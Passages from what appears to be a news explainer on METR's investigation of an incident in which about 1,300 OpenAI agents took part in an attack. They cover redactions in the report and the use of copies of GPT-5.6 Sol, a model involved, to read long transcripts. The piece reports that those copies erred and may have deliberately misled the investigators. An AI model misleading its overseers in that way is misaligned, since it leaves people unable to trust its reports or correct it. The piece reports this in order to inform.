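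The AI Act's logging rules would probably not have applied, even if they had been in force, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

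The researchers had the transcripts, but many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that language models process), so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. These copies made mistakes that took a while to catch, and METR can't rule out that some of them were deliberately misleading.

Despite these difficulties, privacy was a fairly small problem, because the agents were working on test problems instead of running errands for customers. METR attributes several of the redactions to OpenAI's intellectual property. If 1,300 agents working for real people had done the same thing, the transcripts could have included those people's travel plans, medical questions and bank details. Investigators would have had to decide how much of that to read, and whether to give it to another AI system.
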